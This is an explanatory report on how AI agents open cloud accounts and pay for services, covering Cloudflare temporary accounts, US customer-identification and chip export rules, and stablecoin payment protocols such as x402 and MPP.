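Cloudflare suggests that developers who are ready to spend more raise the limit and set budget alerts in their Cloudflare account. Larger projects therefore rely partly on alerts, rather than on a cap alone, to control spending.

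### Cloudflare's temporary accounts

In June 2026, Cloudflare began letting agents publish software without signing up. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque call sign-up "a wall built for humans" in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. An agent working alone in the background has to stop at a sign-up step that would only annoy a developer at the keyboard.

When an agent tries to publish a program without signing in, Cloudflare's tool displays a message about temporary accounts. The agent repeats the command with the temporary option, and Cloudflare creates an account and returns an API token, a working web address and a claim link. The agent can test and republish its program any number of times for 60 minutes. If a person opens the link, signs in or registers, and finishes the claim in that time, the account becomes permanent. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes it. Willison (2026),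 in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, had a coding agent build a small web tool this way and found that the feature worked as advertised. He also pointed out that it is just as useful to people.

With one of these accounts, an agent can publish up to 1,000 files and create one database of up to 100 megabytes, according to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*. It can also run small programs on Cloudflare's network, but it doesn't get its own server where it can install any software.

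Cloudflare replaces the sign-up form with a proof of work, a calculation that takes the requester some computing time. In the documented example, the computer has to compute 16 million hashes in sequence. Each hash depends on the one before, so more computers don't speed up a single calculation. This is little work for one account, but someone who wants thousands has to repeat it for each one. Cloudflare also limits how fast anyone can create accounts and may reject requests that fail further abuse checks, but none of these measures identifies the requester.

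The claim link is as sensitive as a password, because anyone who has it can take over the account. If an agent posted the link in a public discussion, a stranger could take the project.

Cloudflare has since added an interface for other platforms, so a website builder, for example, can show visitors a working preview of their site before they register anywhere. The platform must have the user accept Cloudflare's terms before it creates the account. An agent that uses Cloudflare's own tool instead sees a notice that continuing means accepting the terms, and it may continue without anyone having read them. Cloudflare seems to require more of platforms than of agents, and it isn't obvious why a person whose agent works in the background needs the terms explained any less than a platform's user does.

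The sign-up methods differ mainly in what they ask for and what the new customer can do at first:

| Method | What the customer provides | Main limits at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Email, contact details, payment method, phone code | Five virtual processors and no AI chips by default |
| Google Cloud free trial | Payment method, sometimes a bank account check | $300 over 90 days, no AI chips, no quota requests |
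| Cloudflare through Stripe Projects | A Stripe login, acceptance of the terms, a payment method for paid services | Usually $100 a month |
| Cloudflare temporary account | A proof of work | 60 minutes, small programs and storage |

### What $100 buys

An agent may not need $100 to put a simple website online. Google Cloud lets customers run one very small server free each month in certain US regions, with 30 gigabytes of disk space and one gigabyte of outgoing data. The customer still needs a billing account with a payment method. If a busier site needed a $20-a-month server, $100 would pay for five months.

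Renting AI chips uses up the money much faster. The developer of the Korean speech model expected 50 to 100 hours a month on a single low-end chip to cost about $35 to $140, or roughly $0.70 to $1.40 an hour. At those rates, $100 buys about 70 to 140 hours, which is three to six days if the agent leaves the chip running. The chips that companies use to train large models cost several times as much.

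Suppose the agent wanted 100 of the low-end chips for 30 days. That is 72,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $50,000 to $100,000 at the same rates. A new customer's order would run into these limits:

- **Stripe Projects:** The payment would far exceed the default limit, so the charge would fail until the developer raised it.
- **AWS:** The default quota for servers with AI chips is zero. The order would fail, and the principal would have to wait for AWS to review an increase.
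- **Google Cloud:** A trial customer couldn't request the chips at all. A paying customer would need both the regional and the global quota, and might not get either.

An established company with approved quotas could place the same order through its API key in minutes, unless the key's permissions or limits prevented it. The size of the order alone wouldn't lead anyone to check the company's identity again. Large orders attract scrutiny mainly when the customer is new. For a company that has rented AI chips for years, the limits it sets on its own agent therefore matter more than the provider's checks.

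### Convenience and abuse

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that agents work best by trial and error and need somewhere cheap to publish a program, look at the result and try again. They add that an agent that gets stuck at one provider's sign-up page may take the work to another. A careful provider could therefore lose business to a less careful one, even if developers don't object to the checks themselves. Stripe quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that the customer is "increasingly the agent".

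Critics worry that agents will make fraud easier. One commenter quoted by InfoQ joked that registering domains by hand had been the main thing holding back their efforts to defraud the elderly. Sign-up forms have never stopped determined fraudsters, and a Stripe account with a working card probably leaves at least as good a record as the same card on Cloudflare's own form. But agents are faster than people. A person might open five accounts in an afternoon, while software could open many more if nothing limited the rate.

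Temporary accounts leave a much weaker trail. A scam page can catch its first victim within minutes, so deleting it after an hour isn't enough, and Cloudflare has to find harmful pages quickly. But the accounts offer little computing power and can't be used to buy a domain name. Figures on how many temporary accounts Cloudflare shuts down for abuse would help settle the argument, but its announcement gave none.

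Identity checks don't prevent honest mistakes. In Cloudflare's demonstration video, a commenter noticed that the prompt specified the domain superseal.club but the agent bought superseal.cc. The developer's identity was not in doubt, and a cheap domain falls well within Stripe's default $100 limit. Another developer, Patrick Hughes, described an agent that keeps retrying a faulty request overnight and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill. If every charge used Stripe's token, the default limit would stop the loss at $100, which is still twenty times what the task should have cost. Hughes recommends a hard budget for each run and a kill switch that works faster than the agent. A simpler safeguard for domain purchases would be to have the developer confirm the exact name first.

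Developers also worry about who controls an account that someone else's software opened. One commenter recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-tracking service, but customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io and couldn't transfer them. Stripe says that Projects creates services in accounts the user owns, which should avoid the worst of these problems. But an agent that tries out several databases may leave behind paid subscriptions that the owner forgets about and keeps paying for until someone cancels them. Checking Stripe's overview of spending by provider should make these subscriptions easier to find.

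## Must cloud providers know who their customers are?

As of December 2026, no general US federal rule requires cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who rent servers, as banks must when they open accounts. Providers decide whether to ask for a card or a phone code. The rules that do bind them concern particular customers and very large amounts of computing power. No American provider may serve someone under US sanctions. Since November 19, 2026, supplying advanced AI chips to a foreign data center can also require a license if the center rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

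A much broader duty has existed on paper since 2021, but it doesn't yet bind anyone:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whose identity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Tells the Commerce Department to propose rules; binds no provider directly | Foreign cloud customers |
| Commerce's proposed identification rule (2024) | Proposal only | Foreign cloud customers and the foreign owners of corporate customers |
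| Commerce's chip licensing rule (January 2026) | Binding | Remote users of certain AI chips exported to China or Macau |
| Commerce's remote-access rule (November 2026) | Binding | Companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries that rent a lot of computing power |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill that has passed only the House | Foreign users of controlled technology over a network |

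### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

On January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to steal data and spy, then moving to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that kept no record of who their customers were, so a court order to the American provider revealed little.

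Commerce asked for comments in September 2021, received 21, and published a proposal in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) comes from the part of the department that also runs export controls. It borrows the customer identification program (CIP) from banking. Each provider would write its own program, suited to its services and risks, but every program would have to collect at least:

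- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

Unlike the bank rule, the proposal doesn't require a date of birth or a taxpayer number. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it judged that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity. For a company, the provider would collect the same details about its beneficial owners. The 25% ownership threshold is the same as for banks, but the proposal would also count everyone with substantial control, not just one manager.

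Providers would collect these details from all customers but verify only the foreign ones. They could use documents, other sources or both, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was, which is also the standard for banks. Each provider would have to set out in its program when it will refuse or close an account over a failed check, and how a legitimate customer who fails can correct the problem.

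A provider has to decide whether a customer is foreign before it has verified anything. A customer who appears to be American would not have to prove it, so a foreign hacker has a reason to appear American. Commerce evidently saw this weakness, since it asked commenters whether the required details would be enough to tell foreign customers from others. Verifying everyone would fix it, but most of the burden would then fall on Americans, whom the executive order doesn't cover.

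As at a bank, the customer would have to be an individual or an entity, so the provider would record the details of whoever the agent acts for. The internet address it recorded would often be misleading, because a hosted agent's address might show which assistant the customer uses but not where the customer is.

### Free trials count too

The proposal applies the usual definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), computing resources on which customers run software of their choice, very broadly. It includes free and trial offers, and it covers virtual servers and whole physical machines, whether or not the provider helps to manage them. Commerce says it would also cover proxy services, the systems that translate domain names into internet addresses, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. Many commenters had wanted the widest possible definition,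 to catch as much abuse as possible, while others had wanted to leave out companies that sell only ready-made software or tools for running programs.

Cloudflare's temporary accounts would probably fit this definition, since they are free and let an agent run small programs before anyone signs up. Cloudflare would then have to collect a name, an address and a phone number from whoever sent the agent, which would defeat the purpose of the accounts.

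Orchestrators would have a smaller problem. With Stripe Projects, for example, Cloudflare could record IP addresses itself but would still need a postal address and phone number from Stripe. Stripe could add these to its messages fairly easily, although someone would also have to verify them for foreign users.

A provider could avoid the identification duty by showing Commerce that it follows good security practices to deter abuse. Some commenters opposed such exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. But there is a reasonable case for them, because a provider that quickly finds and stops attacks may prevent more harm than one that keeps copies of identity documents, which attackers can forge. Monitoring server activity also works the same way whether a person or an agent rented the servers.

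Commerce would gain two further powers, which the order calls special measures. After an investigation, it could restrict or ban accounts for customers in a country from which many people abuse American cloud services, or for a particular foreign person with a record of such abuse.

### Reports on large training runs

A second executive order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, added a duty to report on AI training. A provider would have to tell Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer's order could allow the customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have to report such customers to the American provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce.

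The Commerce Department would decide which models counted and update the definition as the technology changed. Until it first did so, Biden's order set the threshold at a total of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train the model, on a large and tightly connected group of machines.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, so the reporting duty lost its main legal basis. Commerce could still require identity checks under the separate 2021 order. Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024, but Commerce appears never to have issued a final version. Its two AI chip rules from 2026 amend the export regulations and don't put the proposal into effect. Commerce expected to give providers about a year to comply, so even if it published a final rule this month, most providers would probably not have to identify their foreign customers until late 2027.

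### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, US export law required an American company to get a license to ship an advanced AI chip to China, but allowed a Chinese company to rent the same chip in a country such as Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an official opinion of January 2009, which the Commerce Department reaffirmed in 2014. According to that opinion, providing computing power through the cloud isn't subject to the export regulations, because no hardware or software changes hands.

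Commerce announced a rule to narrow this gap in mid-November 2026. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The rule took effect when the government published it on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies now, but Commerce may still change it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

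The rule concerns companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China (including Hong Kong). Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to such a company. The Commerce Department decides applications case by case. Recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

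"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200, a chip widely used to train and run AI models, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H200s. Renting that many would cost about $1.6 million a month at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

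Biden's threshold for reporting training runs, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, was in a sense much higher. That threshold was a total amount of work, while TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H200s would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The November rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train the largest models in a reasonable time, though they could still train smaller ones or run existing ones at scale.

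#### How much a data center has to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers to comply with the new control. They must check whether persons in China or the other listed places directly or indirectly own or control the customer. This check is narrower than a bank's, since a data center mainly needs to know which country the company ultimately belongs to.

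Willful ignorance is no defense under US export law, which defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. Suppose a Singapore company with three employees orders 2,000 advanced chips and pays from a bank account in Shanghai. A data center operator that asks no questions could have trouble arguing that it didn't know who the customer was.

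As Morrison Foerster explain, several other features make the rule hard to avoid by accident or design:

- **Linked sites.** Data centers that share work over a network as a unified whole count together toward the threshold.
- **Later changes.** If a center starts serving such a company after it has received the chips, its owner or operator may need a license then, even if it wasn't involved in the original export.
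- **Foreign-made equipment.** US export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product. Here, an American chip inside a foreign server still counts.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop or risk restrictions on their future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal "contestable". That is understandable, because Commerce had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

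Exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that chips will end up with someone else. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are filed, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Commerce may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

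The rule seems largely not to cover data centers in the United States, even though part of the official text refers to data centers "wherever located". The license requirement applies when chips are exported or move between or within foreign countries, and a chip in Virginia stays in Virginia when someone in Shanghai rents it. On this reading, a Chinese company may still be able to rent chips in the United States that it can no longer easily rent in Malaysia. An American provider can at least cut off such a customer at short notice if the government asks, and US courts can order the provider to hand over its records.

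### Remote users of chips sold to China

The most explicit "know your customer" (KYC) duty for cloud services in current US export rules concerns data centers in China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions for this case-by-case review, two of which concern remote users.

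First, the exporter must certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The application must list these procedures and state that the data center will manage and limit the computing services it sells, including for training and running AI models. Second, the exporter must give Commerce a list of remote end users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

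These duties formally bind the American exporter, which has to get the necessary promises from its Chinese customer. Commerce says it will routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of the certification. A data center's list of users will probably be harder to check than the chips' technical specifications, which an independent American laboratory tests before export. A data center that rents computing power by the hour may have thousands of users, and the list could soon be out of date. Agents add to this difficulty because a remote user on the list might run a service through which other people's agents use the chips.

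The Commerce Department expected this change to add only about 100 license applications a year. The conditions apply to a small part of the cloud market, and an American who rents a server from AWS or Google won't notice them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would deal with remote access more directly. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for Commerce's chip rules, to let Commerce control access to technology over a network as well as physical exports. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it died in the Senate. The House passed a new version in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate doesn't appear to have acted on it, and the bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

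The November rule has made the bill less urgent but not redundant. The rule covers remote use only indirectly, by attaching a condition to the export of chips, so it seems to leave a gap for data centers in the US. The bill would let Commerce regulate the renting itself. A clear law would also be harder to challenge in court than a rule that departs from the government's earlier opinion. But the bill would only give Commerce the power to make rules, not require providers to check every customer, so whether an agent's principal had to show identification would depend on the rules Commerce made.

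### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose identity checks only for customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power. Providers would verify these customers, keep records and report high-risk ones to the government. The scheme is meant to warn officials early about dangerous advances in AI and to close the gap in export controls that let restricted companies rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

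Small customers are exempt from the checks because they can't train the most advanced models with the computing power they rent. Checking a student who trains a small speech model would cost money and reveal nothing about frontier AI. The computing threshold for checks would have to change over time, as developers find ways to do more with fewer chips and the most advanced models use more of them.

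Egan and Heim point out that rented chips are in one respect easier to control than sold ones. A government can't easily take back a chip that has left the country, but a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

This scheme and the 2021 executive order address different dangers. A hacker may need only one cheap server, far below any threshold for AI training. A company building a powerful model needs thousands of chips, and a foreign one would face checks under either approach. An agent that rents a server to host a website would face no check under Egan and Heim's scheme, even if no one knew anything about its principal.

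#### Cost

Most commenters on the Commerce Department's plans in 2021 worried that compliance would be expensive. Smaller providers have the most reason to worry, because they would have to set up the same procedures for fewer customers. The 2024 proposal would let American resellers use the customer identification program of the provider whose services they sell, which should lower their costs.

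A threshold reduces the cost much more. Checking a company's ownership might take an employee a few hours. That expense is trivial on an order worth $1 million a month but could exceed the profit on a $20 server. Providers that sell large amounts of computing power also have a commercial reason to check whether the customer can pay.

#### Privacy

Thieves target identity files, and a cloud provider's records can reveal a lot about a customer's work. A journalist or dissident might have good reasons to rent a server without giving a home address. The 2021 order partly addresses this problem by requiring limits on who else can see the information. Commenters also asked Commerce to respect European and Californian privacy law.

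A provider can tell from its billing records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, without reading the customer's code or data. A threshold based on usage therefore need not involve much new surveillance. The privacy objection is much stronger against the 2024 proposal, which would require providers to collect every customer's details and track the internet addresses customers connect from.

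#### Customers who move abroad

Some commenters warned that foreign customers would switch to providers in other countries. India offers some evidence. In 2022 its cybersecurity agency ordered cloud, virtual-server and VPN providers to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers and keep them for at least five years. (A VPN hides a user's internet address by routing traffic through another server.) Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India rather than comply. But they sell privacy, so they had more to lose than an ordinary cloud provider would.

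Small customers can move easily, since thousands of companies around the world rent out basic servers. Large users of AI chips have fewer choices, and the November rule makes moving less useful because it covers American chips in foreign data centers, no matter who owns them. Egan and Heim propose that the US persuade other countries to adopt similar checks. That might work for a few hundred large customers in countries that host many advanced chips, but it is much less realistic for cheap servers, because a single uncooperative country could attract most of the customers who want to avoid identification.

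#### Customers who avoid the checks

Other commenters argued that identity checks wouldn't work because malicious users know how to get around them. This is a serious objection to checks on small accounts, which providers can't afford to examine closely. It is weaker for large orders, which give providers more time and money to investigate. But if providers check only orders above a threshold, a customer can divide its work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. No provider can detect this alone, so someone, probably a government agency, has to be able to combine their records. Banks have long faced the same problem with cash deposits just below a reporting threshold, and the solution there is similar.

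On balance, the case for identifying the largest customers is strong, because there are few of them and each check costs little compared with what the customer spends. The case for identifying everyone who rents a server depends on how many attacks it would prevent, and neither the 2021 order nor the comments that Commerce summarized establishes that number.

### Domain names

An agent that publishes a website usually needs a domain name as well as a server. The 2024 proposal leaves out domain registration because registering a name gives the customer no computing power. However, ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, has contracts that require registrars (the companies that sell names) to collect contact details for .com and other generic endings. Within 15 days of registration, the registrar must get a response from the customer's email address or phone number, for example by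 having the customer click a link. If the customer doesn't respond, the registrar must verify the details manually or suspend the name.

Like the phone code at AWS, this check shows only that someone, possibly an agent, can receive the message. A registrar can also cancel a domain name if the customer deliberately gave false details, but this normally happens only after a complaint, by which time a scam site may already have harmed people.

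The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires domain registrars and the organizations that run domain endings to keep accurate registration data, including the customer's name, email address and phone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying it. They must answer justified requests for the data, such as those from the police, within 72 hours. Several commenters on the 2021 order wanted American investigators to have better access to such records, which had become harder to obtain after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018.

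The EU has no comparable general duty for cloud providers to identify customers. NIS2 requires larger providers to protect their systems and report serious incidents. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell on them, but it does not require web hosts to identify everyone who rents a server. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not the cloud provider.

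### A small server for an American

Suppose an agent uses its American principal's API key to rent a $20-a-month server in Virginia. No federal rule requires the provider to check anyone's identity before starting the server. The provider may screen the account name against the sanctions list, but it doesn't have to ask for a passport to prove that the name is real.

If Commerce adopted its 2024 proposal, the provider would need the principal's contact, payment and internet-address details. It would not have to verify them, because the principal is a US person. If the principal resold part of the server to someone abroad, the provider would have to verify the foreign customer's identity, assuming it found out about the resale.

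### A large order for AI chips

If the agent works for a company and orders 1,000 H200s, their total TPP is about 15.8 million. That exceeds the November threshold, but the consequences depend on who owns the company and where the chips are.

If the company and its owners are American, the threshold doesn't matter. A provider will almost certainly want a signed contract before reserving so many chips, but for business reasons. If the company belongs to a Chinese group and the chips are in Malaysia, the data center needs to make sure a license covers the arrangement. It can't just accept the agent's word that its principal is a Singapore startup, because what matters is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Company registers and ownership documents are better evidence, and a person at the data center will probably want to review them. If the same Chinese-owned company rents the chips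 in Virginia, the November rule doesn't seem to apply.

An order for 100 H200s would total about 1.6 million TPP, well below the threshold, but a data center with ten such customers can't assume it is safe. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Companies can use the comment period to ask Commerce how it will add up the computing power provided to several smaller customers.

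### An order through a foreign reseller

In the third case, a reseller in Singapore has an account with an American cloud provider and rents out server capacity in small portions. An agent rents one portion for a customer in a third country. The American provider knows the reseller but may know nothing about the agent or that customer. If someone uses the server for an attack, investigators will get the reseller's name from the provider. They then have to ask the reseller, which may be beyond the reach of US courts and may have recorded only an email address.

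The 2024 proposal would require American cloud providers to ensure that their foreign resellers run their own identification programs and verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have to report to the Commerce Department on those programs. American resellers would have the same duties as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not count as US providers. A multinational company could therefore face different rules depending on which of its subsidiaries signed the contract.

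The November rule covers "direct or indirect access", so it still applies to a large order of AI chips placed through a reseller. A data center in Singapore that rents 1,000 H200s to a local reseller needs a license if it knows that the reseller passes them on to a Chinese company, so it should ask who the reseller's largest customers are. The data center may also have needed a license to receive the chips, because Singapore is one of the five countries with the new export requirement. A small server triggers neither requirement, and the reseller can still rent it to an agent without asking whom the agent works for.

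## What changes when an agent pays in stablecoins?

A cloud provider that doesn't ask for a passport usually still asks for a card, and the bank that issued the card has identified its customer. An agent can pay without that bank by using stablecoins, which are dollar-pegged tokens that it can hold and spend without a bank account. They move on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly.

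### A wallet without a bank

To create a blockchain wallet, software picks a very large random number as the private key and calculates a public address from it. This takes less than a second, and no company has to approve the wallet or learn the owner's name. Anyone can send stablecoins to the address, and whoever has the private key can spend them.

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects early experiments with agents to happen on public blockchains because banks don't accept software as a customer, but does not suggest that blockchains are safer.

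A wallet is mainly a convenience for an agent that works for someone. The principal can put $10 in it and know that the agent can't spend more. A wallet matters more to an agent with no principal, which has few other ways to pay. But a new wallet is empty, so the agent has to receive or earn money before it can buy anything. It also has to keep the wallet's key safe. A bank can replace a lost card, but if the agent loses the only copy of its key, nobody can spend the money.

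### One x402 payment

The rules that browsers and websites use to communicate have reserved a code, 402, for "Payment Required" since 1997, but nobody standardized its use, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026). Coinbase's x402 protocol puts the code to work. Suppose an agent comparing kettles wants a price report from a data service that charges one cent. Cloudflare's *x402* gives these steps:

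1. **Request.** The agent asks the service's server for the report.
2. **Payment required.** The server replies with code 402, the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, and the seller's address.
3. **Signed payment.** The agent's software signs a payment authorization with its private key and repeats the request with the authorization attached.
4. **Settlement.** The server checks the authorization and submits it to the blockchain, which moves one cent to the seller. Most servers leave this to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for them.
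5. **Delivery.** The server returns the report and a confirmation of the payment.

The agent needs no account, password or API key. The facilitator never holds the money, and it can't redirect the payment because the agent has already signed the amount and the seller's address. If the price isn't known in advance, as with an AI model billed by the length of its answer, the agent can instead authorize a maximum, and the seller charges for actual use.

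The seller learns that a certain address has paid, which may be all it needs to know to sell a one-cent report. There is also no card issuer that could reverse the payment later. But if the report turns out to be empty, the payment process gives the agent no way to reclaim the cent, so a refund depends on the seller.

### The cost of a one-cent purchase

Card processors typically charge a percentage plus a fixed fee. At Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a seller would pay about 30 cents in fees on a one-cent sale. Stripe's *Machine payments* therefore sets a minimum of 50 cents for card payments by agents using its Shared Payment Tokens. The minimum for payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from Circle, is one cent.

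Blockchains charge fees too. With x402, the facilitator often pays them, and Stripe can cover them for some payments under its own protocol. A fee of a tenth of a cent would take 10% of a one-cent sale, so very small purchases depend on fees staying tiny or on somebody subsidizing them.

Cards can handle small purchases if the seller combines them, such as by making one $5 charge for 500 reports. The seller then has to open an account for the customer and either trust them to pay or ask for a deposit. Stablecoins help most when an agent buys from a seller it may never deal with again. They help less with the $60 kettle, where the card fee would be about $2.04 and the buyer might want a bank's help if it never arrives.

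### Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and the blockchain startup Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. It uses the same exchange as x402. The main difference is that an agent can also pay by card. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa wrote the specifications for card payments. Cloudflare says software built for MPP can also pay existing x402 services.

In an MPP session, an agent runs up charges of less than a cent each and then settles the total, which must be at least one cent. According to Stripe's *MPP*, Stripe automatically converts incoming stablecoins and adds the money to the seller's ordinary Stripe balance, so the seller can accept them without managing cryptocurrency. The seller can also issue refunds through Stripe.

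Businesses in every US state can accept card payments from agents, but those in New York can't yet accept stablecoins through Stripe. Businesses in more than 30 other countries can request access to stablecoin payments. Even if the agent isn't checked, Stripe reviews each seller's request before turning on stablecoin payments and may ask the seller for more details.

### Cloudflare Wallets

Cloudflare announced its wallets together with cloudflare.pay on August 4, 2026. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes two kinds. A person or company adds money to an account wallet, then creates virtual wallets that agents can spend from with an API key. The owner can set an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum for each payment. In Papper's example, a company gives every employee $100 a week for AI services, and anyone who needs more has to ask a human.

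When Cloudflare launched its stablecoin wallets for AI agents, users could claim a name for their wallet but could not put money in it or pay with it, as The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents* (2026) reported the same day. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) notes that some people were already complaining about others grabbing names.

The selling side is further along than the buying side. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets a website charge agents through x402, and its first sellers include Stocktwits, a social network for investors (Cloudflare, *Monetization Gateway beta*, 2026). As of September 30, the gateway was in a closed test for eligible buyers and sellers in the US. Cloudflare plans to make it widely available by early 2027 (Grigera Naón, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, 2026). AWS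 made a similar feature generally available in June.

### Where identity checks return

An agent can create a wallet anonymously, but it usually meets companies that check identity when it gets money, keeps it or spends it.

**Exchanges** convert ordinary money into stablecoins and back. US law treats them as financial businesses that must guard against money laundering, and they normally identify customers before letting them trade. If a principal buys $50 of USDC on an exchange and sends it to an agent's wallet, the exchange has a record linking the wallet to the principal, which investigators can ask for.

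Issuers can freeze their tokens. Circle and Tether, the two largest, have built their coins' software so that they can stop a particular address from moving the coins. The Defiant puts the value of Circle's coins at $72.2 billion and Tether's at $183.2 billion, out of $307.7 billion for all stablecoins, so the two companies can freeze about 83% of the supply. But an issuer first has to learn which address to freeze, and by then the money may have moved elsewhere.

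With a **hosted wallet**, a company keeps the private keys. Like a bank, the company can identify its customers, refuse a payment or close an account. An agent that uses a hosted wallet depends on the company, even though the agent's payments travel over a public blockchain.

Sellers can ask for identification as well as payment. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) points out that a website receiving a stablecoin payment can't tell whom the agent represents or whether that person approved the purchase. The Boston company Proof has introduced a protocol, x401, that lets a website require proof of both before it accepts the agent, using a government identity document and a biometric signature. Under Papper's milder approach, agents may choose whether to identify themselves, and sellers may favor those that do.

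These checks mostly identify the principal or the owner of a wallet. A principal who has passed an exchange's checks can still hand the wallet to an agent without telling anyone, just as a bank customer can lend an agent a card.

### The GENIUS Act

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on stablecoins, on July 18, 2025. It will allow only approved companies to issue payment stablecoins in the US. For every dollar of coins, an issuer must hold at least a dollar in safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits and short-term government debt. It must also publish the makeup of its reserves every month.

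The act also applies the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, to issuers. Each issuer must:

- run programs to prevent money laundering and comply with sanctions
- keep records, and monitor and report suspicious transactions
- maintain a customer identification program (CIP)
- be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law

The identification duty covers only people with an account at the issuer and high-value transactions. Most holders of USDC bought it from an exchange or received it from someone else, and an agent that gets $50 of USDC from its principal normally has no account with Circle, the issuer. The duty to be able to freeze coins is much broader because it applies to coins wherever they are held.

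The act's restrictions on issuing and offering stablecoins do not apply to direct transfers between two individuals acting on their own behalf, or to transactions through wallets that individuals control themselves. Congress wrote both exemptions with people in mind and did not specify whether they apply when software uses the wallet.

Much of the detail depends on federal regulators, who had until July 18, 2026, to issue their rules. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed an application procedure in December 2025, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed much broader rules in February 2026. The Treasury has to adapt the anti-money-laundering rules to each issuer's size and complexity. The act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the main regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. From July 2028, US exchanges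 and similar firms generally may not offer coins from unapproved issuers.

### International standards on self-held wallets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering, which place duties on businesses that exchange, transfer or store crypto-assets for customers. Under its 2021 guidance, the standards don't directly cover payments between two self-held wallets, because no such business takes part. The standards don't require people who control their own wallets to identify themselves to anyone, and the guidance makes no separate provision for agents.

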